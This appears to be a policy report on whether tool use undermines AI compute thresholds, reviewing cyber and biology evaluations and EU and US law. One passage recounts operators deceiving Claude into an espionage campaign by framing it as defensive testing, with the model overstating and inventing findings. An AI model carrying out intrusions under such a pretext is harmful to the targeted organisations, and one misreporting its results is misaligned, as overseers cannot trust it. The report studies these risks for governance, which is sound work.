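Compute thresholds are meant to identify models that could help cause severe harm, but higher scores on exams or software tests don't necessarily make a model dangerous. Two of the main concerns are cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tools make a large difference in cyber tests, and the best systems can now take over a simulated company network on their own. The most striking cyber results all come from frontier models, although models that anyone can download are now only months behind. In biology, a randomised trial found no clear benefit from language models, but it didn't isolate the effect of tools.

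### Google's bug-finding agents

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, described Naptime, a harness that a model uses to find security flaws in software. It gave the model a code browser, a place to run Python and a debugger, which shows what happens inside a program as it runs. When the model reported a flaw, the harness ran the program to check that the flaw was real.

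They tested it on a set of exercises from Meta. In Meta's version, a model read a program's source code and had to reply with a single input that would break the program, without writing out any reasoning. Naptime let the model reason, use the tools and take up to 16 steps. These are the scores, from 0 to 1, when each model had 20 attempts at every exercise:

| Model | Buffer overflow, Meta's prompt | Buffer overflow, Naptime | Memory corruption, Meta's prompt | Memory corruption, Naptime |
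|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

(The memory-corruption scores come from a rerun after Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended easy solution.)

Glazunov and Brand report improvements of up to 20 times, but that figure compares Meta's score for GPT-4 Turbo on a single attempt (0.05) with Naptime's score on 20 attempts (1.00). When both scores are based on 20 attempts, the improvement is fivefold. Naptime also changed several things at once, so some of the gain comes from letting the model reason and correct itself rather than from the debugger or code browser.

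These were small artificial programs, and the model had information on how to reach the flaw in each one. Later that year, Google Project Zero (2024) reported that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an exploitable flaw of this kind in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

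The agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, started from a recent change to SQLite's code and looked for related mistakes. Its first test failed because it needed a component that wasn't installed. The agent read the error message, searched the code for a component it could use instead, and eventually made the program crash. Its theory of the flaw had been vague until then, and the flaw it hit was slightly different from the one it was looking for. After the crash, it explained the cause accurately. The debugger's output therefore helped it work out what the flaw was.

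Google Project Zero also tried to find the flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks, but did not find it in 150 hours of processor time. The team still thought that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

### A simulated attack on a company network

Finding one flaw is a small part of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a longer test called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The AI agent starts with access to the network, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

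A model needs tools to attempt this test, because it has to run commands on the network and read the results. The test therefore shows what a model can do with tools, but it can't measure how much they add, because there is no meaningful score without them for comparison.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

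AISI then tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable parameters, together with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) compared it with GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models, and with closed American models whose safeguards the testers had switched off:

| Model | Open weights? | Average steps reached, of 32 | Complete attacks |
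|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | No | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Strongest US models by August 2026 | No | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones. It has no defenders responding to the intrusion, it doesn't penalize the agent for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure a path to full control exists. AISI concludes that the successful models can attack small, weakly defended networks, and says it doesn't know how they would do against well-defended ones.

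Other tests give some reason for doubt. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which used a new set of simulated networks, found that current AI systems miss hidden weaknesses, vary a lot between runs and struggle with long chains of steps after breaking in. They also left warning signs when defences were active. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has noted that attacks by current models tend to be fairly easy to detect.

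### What more inference compute adds

How far an agent gets in The Last Ones also depends on how many tokens it can use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, and that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million. For the example model, even 100 million tokens would take only about 1/450,000 as much compute as training.

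AISI found a similar effect on shorter tasks that each test a particular skill. When it raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of expert work to about 14 hours.

AISI's fitted curves imply that an agent needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens for a task that would take a person ten times as long. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these probably matter most for severe harm.

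Each further gain gets more expensive, though. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the success rate rose by about the same number of points each time the token limit doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On that curve, each doubling adds about 5 points, so the next 5 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt. Many attackers can still afford that, since an attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60.

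Newer models made better use of these large token budgets than older ones, even with the same type of harness, so more tokens don't simply make up for a weaker model.

Tools seem to make extra compute more useful because they let an agent test its work and recover from mistakes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with large compute budgets on seven benchmarks. On health questions without tools, every model stopped improving within the usual budget, whereas cyber scores kept rising. But scores on Humanity's Last Exam also kept rising, even though the models had no tools there. Telling a model when its answer was wrong and letting it try again helped a lot on that benchmark.

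Agents in the cyber tests also received feedback on whether they had succeeded. That may be less of an advantage than it sounds, since a real attacker can often see whether an attack has worked.

### An espionage campaign with ordinary tools

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had built its own framework around Claude Code. *Sovereign by necessity?* also describes how the operators deceived the model by presenting the work as defensive security testing.

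According to Anthropic, the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. It overstated some findings and occasionally made things up, so the operators had to check its results.

The group relied mostly on freely available security-testing software and wrote little malware of its own. Anthropic concludes that the campaign's capability came from coordinating ordinary tools rather than from technical invention. Anyone could have connected these tools to another model. A model that could choose between them and interpret their output was probably scarcer, as was the framework that kept the work going.

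The case shows that people have used this kind of system in a real attack, but not how much the tools or the model added. Nobody knows how many organisations the same group would have broken into without AI, or with a weaker model in the same framework. The account also comes from the company whose product the group used, and outsiders can't easily check the 80% to 90% figure.

### A randomised trial in biology

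The evidence in biology comes from an experiment in which people did the physical work. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to working with viruses. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

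Those percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, a difference of one person. Because so few people succeeded, the uncertainty is large. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points lower with language models to 6 points higher, so the trial can't rule out that the models nearly doubled the completion rate.

The results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable to the models. The group with language models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

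The comparison group should have web search because a novice who wants to do harm already has it. If that group had worked without the internet, the other group might have done better just because it could find published instructions and videos, and the measured effect of the language models would have included help that a search engine could give. Because both groups have internet access, the trial measures what the models add to what people can already look up.

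For the same reason, the trial doesn't show what web search adds to a model. Testing that would require at least one more group, whose members could use a language model but had no access to the internet, either directly or through the model. If this group did much worse than the group that had both, search would matter, but the difference might come from people's own searches rather than the model's.

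The trial also used models from mid-2025. In AISI's network test, the best average rose from 16 steps with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 28.5 by August. Progress in cyberattacks doesn't guarantee progress in biology, where a novice still has to handle cells and equipment correctly. But a regulator can't infer from the trial how much help a late-2026 model would give, particularly one that could search the literature and analyse data by itself.

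### Do tools help only models that are already powerful?

Big Sleep, the espionage campaign and the first complete network attack all used models at or near the frontier of their time. Tools may make only the most powerful models more dangerous, and a compute threshold should catch those anyway. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to their own argument in *Position* that AI rules focus too much on models. They reply that as the capabilities available to everyone rise, more people can cause serious harm, even if the best systems still depend on frontier models.

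The Naptime results partly support the objection. On the buffer-overflow exercises, the harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 0.80 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by only 0.02. Glazunov and Brand explain that an agent has to request the right code, write a working Python script, run the target program and report the result, and that smaller models often fail at one of these steps.

However, the smaller models struggled partly because Meta's instructions never said that the task was to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with Naptime rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve too but didn't report a test. On the memory-corruption exercises, all four models gained from Naptime. Gemini 1.5 Flash gained about as much as the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.27 and 0.26), while GPT-3.5 Turbo gained only 0.07.

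In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. For most of 2025, the gap for open-weight models was 6 to 10 months. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, later completed the whole attack once.

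A system that succeeds once in ten attempts may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At $85 a run, such a system would cost about $850 per success. On a defended network, though, each failed attempt would give the defenders a chance to notice the attack.

Models with similar tools still performed differently. On 41 exercises based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code the attacker chooses. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 exercises. Newer closed models have also kept improving. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 cyber challenges,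 while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

These open-weight models are large. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as the example model. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, like the example, it would reach the European threshold even with only 4% of its parameters active for each token. Its success shows that dangerous capabilities are spreading beyond closed models, but provides little evidence about models below the threshold.

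There is little evidence about those. AISI doesn't appear to have published a result on The Last Ones for a model known to be as small as the example. In earlier experiments, a 30-billion-parameter model with a coding environment beat frontier models without one, but a short program solved that whole task. Attacking a network requires many separate decisions, and the agent has to keep track of what it has learned over millions of tokens.

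AISI can't tell whether the open-weight models stalled because they lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or because they couldn't follow a long plan. More tools may not help much if the models lack the skill, but a better harness might help them complete more steps if the problem is following the plan. AISI made no special effort to adapt its harness to these models.

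## Do existing laws count tools?

None of the laws and bills discussed here adds tools to a model's training compute. In the European Union, tools can still lead to extra duties, because the European Commission can consider them when deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold. The American state laws use training compute to decide which models they cover, so tools can't bring a smaller model under them. Under a federal bill now in Congress, adding a tool could trigger a new risk report, but only if the model was trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and its own developer adds the tool.

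### Training compute in the AI Act

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the text as of 27 July 2026 and marks no changes to these rules from the Digital Omnibus, a recent package of amendments.

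High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The legal test therefore depends on what a model can do, and it gets harder to meet as the best models improve. In principle, the example model would pose systemic risk at $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP if it were as capable as the most advanced models. But its provider would not have to notify the European Commission, whose 2025 guidelines list only two conditions that require notification, both concerning compute. One is crossing $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the other applies to firms that retrain a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

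The compute total is cumulative and includes the provider's later fine-tuning, because the Commission treats whatever a provider does to a model after the start of the main training run as development of the same model. Suppose the developer of the example model used another $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to teach it to search and write code. The total would then reach the threshold, but only because of the extra training. Using the finished system would add nothing, because the Act does not count inference compute (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*).

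Tools do matter if a provider above the threshold argues that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission strongly advises such providers to describe "expected tool use", along with details like the number of parameters and the training data. A provider that planned to sell its model with a browser, but relied on scores from tests run without tools, would leave out information the Commission has asked about.

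### Tools as a reason to designate a model

Under current law, tools can help bring a model under stricter rules only through the Commission's power to designate individual models. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, the list begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. *Recital 111*, from the Act's preamble, gives further examples, including a model's level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to". In its answers to companies' questions, the Commission states that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation, and cites point (e) of the annex.

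However, the Commission has to start the process, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A provider below the threshold has no duty to report that tools have made its model more capable. The Commission may therefore learn of the added capability only after people have been using the system for some time. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

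It's also unclear which tools count. Anyone can connect an open-weight model to a browser or a debugger, so "the tools it has access to" could mean the tools its provider supplies, the ones customers normally use, or any that someone could attach. The widest reading fits the technical evidence best, but it would make the criterion much less useful for telling models apart, because most current models can call the same tools.

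Designation is harder still because the comparison is with the most advanced models, which have search and coding environments too. If the Commission tested every model with tools, the example would probably still trail the leaders, even if it did far better than it had without them. The Commission can also designate a model based on its impact, and the criteria include its number of business and end users. A system's popularity could therefore be a reason to designate its model even if that model is well behind the frontier.

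### When does a firm that modifies a model become its provider?

The AI Act doesn't specify when a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains how the Commission's guidelines try to fill this gap. The firm becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat using more than a third of the original training compute as a sign of such a change. If the firm can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure, it can use fallback thresholds, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

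A third of the example model's original training compute is $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. To use that much, a firm would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about 1.5 million dollars at the price used earlier. Fine-tuning it on as many tokens as Toolformer's developers used would take about one 19,000th as much compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommended counting fine-tuning towards the American threshold when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, which is less than half the Commission's limit. They based this on their estimate that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of that compute. Training a model to use tools would usually fall far below both limits. Pistillo and Villalobos also say that scaffolding needs further study, and leave it out of their proposals.

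It would be a stretch to apply the Commission's modification rule to tools. Connecting a search engine doesn't change the model's parameters, and under the Act a model with added components, such as a user interface, is an AI system. The Commission's criterion is only indicative, though, so a firm could in theory make a significant change with less compute. The guidelines also don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, notes that even when a firm does become a provider, its duties cover only its own modification.

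### Executive Order 14110 and the state laws

Executive Order 14110, now revoked, set a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set more detailed technical conditions. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards that figure. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* criticises adding up a model's training compute, partly because a model's capability in use also depends on the tools available to it. The order's reporting rules required developers to share the results of any tests of a model's ability to use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, but only for models already above the threshold.

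In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which explicitly covered added software. It applied to models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and 100 million dollars to train, and to "derivatives" of those models, including unmodified copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, and any copy "combined with other software". A large model connected to a coding environment would have been a derivative, but the example model would not, because the bill did not cover anything built on a model below the threshold.

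Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he said the central question was whether to regulate based on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks.

California then enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The law applies to whoever trained the model, so it doesn't cover a firm that only adds tools.

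New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same approach and also has a $500 million revenue condition. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, which describes the federal bill discussed next, names a third state law, Illinois's SB 315, as closely related to the other two.

The revenue conditions don't extend coverage to small models with powerful tools. They exempt smaller companies from some of the duties that come with a large model, but a company with only small models has no duties under SB 53, however much it earns.

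### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives with four other members. Obernolte's office calls it a national, risk-based framework (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). On 9 September, LegiScan listed it as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (*US HB9925*, 2026). Congress can still pass the bill after the November elections, but it will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

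The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same figure of $10^{26}$ operations and also counts later fine-tuning. It has three tiers, and each higher tier adds to the duties of the ones below. Revenue and spending are totals over the past 36 months:

| Developer of a model above $10^{26}$ | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
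| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a risk framework, register, and have a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Have an independent organisation assess its safety measures at least every six months |

The bill's licences are for the organisations that assess the very large developers. No developer would need a licence to release a model, but large developers would have to register and pay a fee to develop or operate a frontier model.

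Adding a tool, such as a coding environment, could count as a substantial modification. This is a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, such as "adding a new feature", that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The developer would then have to publish a new report, including the results of any assessment, before or when it offered the tool. Whether a tool qualified would depend largely on the detailed criteria, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write.

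The definition of catastrophic risk has two exceptions relevant to tools. The first covers information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, so a model that only passes on a web page wouldn't create such a risk. The second covers harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. This second exception would be hard to apply to the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, because Claude carried out most of the campaign, even though the operators also used ordinary security tools.

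The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If a model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP turned out to be dangerous with the right tools, Congress would have to change the law to cover it. The European Commission has more freedom, because it can amend its threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators.

In *AI #179 Part 2*, the newsletter writer thezvi describes the bill as a federal version of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though he hadn't yet read it in full. He reports that one early critic objected that the regulator could change the thresholds. Under the text as introduced, any change would reduce the number of developers covered. He is reluctant to accept the bill's permanent limits on state law. These would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate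 firms that only deploy models, including many that add tools.

thezvi also describes a second federal proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require some companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers' access. It applies to large companies that host models, so it would stop a hosted system along with its tools. It would have no effect on copies of an open-weight model that other people run.

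### Where tools appear in each law

Tools can affect whether a law applies to a model, or they can affect how a developer has to test a model that the law already covers. The laws differ on both:

| Law or bill | Status | Can tools bring a model under it? | Do tools matter in testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, if the Commission designates the model | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
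| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | No | Yes, in the test results that developers had to report |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No specific rule |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | No specific rule |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee in September 2026 | No | Yes, if a new tool makes a new risk assessment necessary |

The European testing duties cover risks from a model's autonomy and its use as an agent, and the EU's Code of Practice gives the details. Like the American duties, they apply only once a model is in the stricter category. For a model below the threshold, tools can therefore lead to these tests only if the Commission designates the model as belonging to that category.

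### Adding tools to the example model

Suppose a firm downloads the 70-billion-parameter model, connects it to a search engine and a coding environment, and sells the result to companies as a research assistant. It does no further training.

In the EU, the original developer still owes only the ordinary duties of a general-purpose provider. The firm has used none of the $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP that would suggest it had become a provider of the model, so it owes only the duties that come with selling an AI system:

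- It mustn't sell a system that breaks the Act's bans, such as the ban on harmful manipulation.
- It has to make sure users know that they are dealing with an AI system.
- If it sells the assistant for a sensitive purpose such as screening job applicants, it will also have to meet the rules for high-risk systems. EU lawmakers have postponed these rules to December 2027 for sensitive uses of this kind.

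Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Being good at breaking into company networks wouldn't by itself make the research assistant high-risk, and the Act wouldn't specifically require the firm to test for that ability.

The Commission could respond by designating the model, partly because of its tools. But the duties would then fall on the model's provider, which is still the original developer. That developer would have to assess and reduce risks that arise from another firm's product, even though it can't control that firm's harness or recall parameters that people have already downloaded.

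In the United States, neither company would have any obligations under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act, because the model's compute is 6% of their threshold. Illinois's law probably leads to the same result, because Trahan's office links it closely to the other two state laws. The outcome would be the same even if the firm selling the assistant had $10 billion in revenue.

### Adding tools to a larger model

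Now suppose the firm does the same with an open-weight model trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is above both thresholds:

| Law or bill | Original developer | Firm that adds the tools |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | The same duties for AI systems as before |
| SB 53 | Publish a report on the model and report critical incidents; with revenue above $500 million, also publish a risk framework | None |
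| FRONTIER Act, if it passes | The duties for its tier | None |

(With Llama 3 405B, which is above only the European threshold, neither company would owe anything under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act.)

The original developer now has many more obligations, but those of the firm that adds the tools have hardly changed. That firm benefits from the original developer's tests, which should have covered some uses with tools but may not have included the firm's own harness or the private data it connects.

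Under the FRONTIER Act, it would matter a lot which company adds a tool. If the original developer offered its model with a coding environment, it might have to assess the risks again and publish a report. Nobody would have to do so if another firm added the same coding environment to the same model, even though the resulting system could be just as dangerous.

Fine-tuning the larger model could change the firm's position, but the EU and the FRONTIER Act would treat it very differently. Under the European criterion, the Commission would treat the firm as a provider only if it used more than $6.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. That is almost seven times the amount that creates a presumption of systemic risk for a new model, and it would cost about 47 million dollars. This is partly reasonable, because the original developer has already had to evaluate the model, but it lets a firm retrain the most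 powerful models extensively without becoming a provider.

The FRONTIER Act instead appears to add a firm's fine-tuning compute to that of the original training. A firm that used $10^{25}$ FLOP to fine-tune another company's model of $9.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would bring the total to $1.05 \times 10^{26}$ and could become a frontier developer. In Europe, the same fine-tuning would be about 11% of the original compute, well below the one-third threshold. If the firm connected the model to tools without training it, neither rule would apply to the firm.

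The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers have a similar gap. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including particular uses or means of access. The order would also cover fine-tuned or compressed versions of the model and versions merged with another model. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates, their successors, and people who knew about the order and acted in concert with them. It might not cover a firm that had downloaded the parameters earlier and worked independently.

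Reporting incidents would also be harder when one company makes the model and another sells the system. Suppose a customer used the firm's system in a cyberattack that caused more than a billion dollars in damage. The original developer would have to report the incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened. The firm would probably find out first because it could see the system's logs, but it would not have to report the attack or tell the developer.

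## Do tools defeat compute thresholds?

Tools weaken compute thresholds but don't make them useless. Models gain different amounts of capability from tools, so legislators can't correct for tools by dividing the threshold by a single number. Over some range of training compute, regulators can no longer tell from compute alone which system is more capable. Most proposed fixes either bring many more models under the rules or solve a different problem.

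### The case against thresholds

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere's policy briefing *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which draws on the essay, lists tool use and retrieval among the ways to make a model more capable without necessarily using more training compute. The briefing contrasts compute thresholds with those for low birth weight and for obstacles near airports, which measure quantities with a direct and well-documented link to harm.

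The briefing's main evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. This evidence is limited because training compute also depends on the amount of training text, and developers have been training small models on increasing amounts of it. The gap in compute is therefore usually narrower than the gap in size. Newer models also benefit from better training methods. Still, if a model outperforms one that used more training compute, for whatever reason, a fixed threshold can cover the weaker model and miss the stronger one.

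Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, raises a practical worry about the European threshold. The European Commission can designate models below it but can't examine every general-purpose model, so in practice it uses the threshold to decide where to look. That works while a few well-known companies build all the leading models. If more companies reach the frontier without very large training runs, the Commission will need another way to find them.

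### Gains from inference, systems and assets

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call improvements that don't come from a model's training "non-model gains". They divide them by source:

- **Inference gain** comes from using more compute when the model runs. One such technique brought a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
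- **Systems gain** comes from what people build around the model, including tools and harnesses, and from fine-tuning it for a narrow use. Once someone publishes the recipe for a good harness, anyone can copy it.
- **Asset gain** comes from restricted resources that the model's developer and testers don't have, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws or specialised hardware.

A browser and a coding environment bring systems gain, and usually some inference gain, because the model processes more tokens when it uses them. If a government connected a search tool to a private list of undisclosed software flaws, the benefit of the list would be asset gain. Few organisations hold such assets, so asset gain affects fewer systems, but it is the hardest kind of gain for outsiders to estimate.

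Goemans and colleagues question not only compute thresholds but any approach that relies mostly on testing a model and adding safeguards before release. They want to supplement such rules rather than replace them.

### How far can inference compute replace training?

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that inference gain threatens to break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. He uses a rule of thumb that can be written as

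$$\log_{10} E = \log_{10} C + 0.7 \times \log_{10} k$$

where $C$ is the model's training compute, $k$ is the factor by which its inference compute grows, and $E$ is the training compute of a model that would perform as well without the extra inference. For a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the right-hand side is 24 + 2.8 = 26.8. That makes $E$ about $6 \times 10^{26}$, which Ord rounds up to $10^{27}$.

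By the same rule, the 70-billion-parameter example would need about twice its usual inference compute to match a $10^{25}$ model, and about 50 times as much to match a $10^{26}$ model. An agent that works through a million tokens already uses 1,000 times as much inference compute as a chatbot that writes a thousand.

Ord expects the rule to have limits. With many techniques, extra inference compute eventually stops helping, and a model at the level of GPT-4 probably couldn't make use of 100,000 times as much. But he saw AI companies quickly raising the amount that models can use. He suggested that OpenAI's deep research, which was based on its o3 model, might already outperform a system pre-trained on $10^{26}$ FLOP. Deep research also searches the web, so some of its performance came from tools.

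In August 2026, MIRI published an analysis, written by Fernando Ruiloba Portilla during a fellowship, that tests Ord's argument on public benchmark results. It doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. Models trained with about $10^{24}$ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while models trained with about $10^{25}$ FLOP needed 111,300. According to the analysis, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to match the larger model's performance, which is almost exactly Ord's rule. The token counts give a factor of only 14, so inference may be a slightly better substitute for training than the stated rate implies.

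The disagreement is therefore about how far inference compute can substitute for training compute. In the data, scores levelled off at some number of tokens in every period, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. The cleanest comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. The analysis concludes that thresholds remain useful and that extra inference is unlikely to make a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP perform like one trained with $10^{27}$.

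That conclusion may not hold for systems with tools. Most of the plateaus appeared on exam-style questions, but the best of AISI's cyber agents, which could run commands, was still improving at 100 million tokens. The analysis also has limited data, relies on estimates of training compute for most closed models, and leaves out methods that generate many answers and keep the best. In the same data, the number of tokens a model can use productively has generally grown over time.

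### The case for keeping thresholds

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure, but argue that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They think a cruder measure should trigger lighter duties. They compare compute thresholds with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. That number gives regulators a workable place to start, even though a platform doesn't become dangerous when it gains its 45-millionth user.

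*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar point about registration, where a mistake mainly creates unnecessary paperwork. This point addresses the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but not the complaint that they miss smaller models that tools have made dangerous.

Defenders can also argue that tools help capable models most, so the dangerous systems will mostly be built on models above the threshold. The evidence for this is mixed. In Google's Naptime tests, the harness helped GPT-4 Turbo far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo on one set of exercises, but on Humanity's Last Exam, weaker models seemed to gain more from tools. This may be because, as Goemans and colleagues suggest, simple tools matter less as models become more competent, but complex systems that take many steps can help strong models more than weak ones. If they are right, the argument is stronger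 for long cyberattacks than for looking up facts.

A third defence of compute thresholds is that almost everyone can get the same tools. If a search engine improves every model, the ones with the most training compute should still be the best. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, observes that frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. The comparison of 54 benchmarks in Harbor also supports this defence, since scores varied about five times as much between models as between harnesses.

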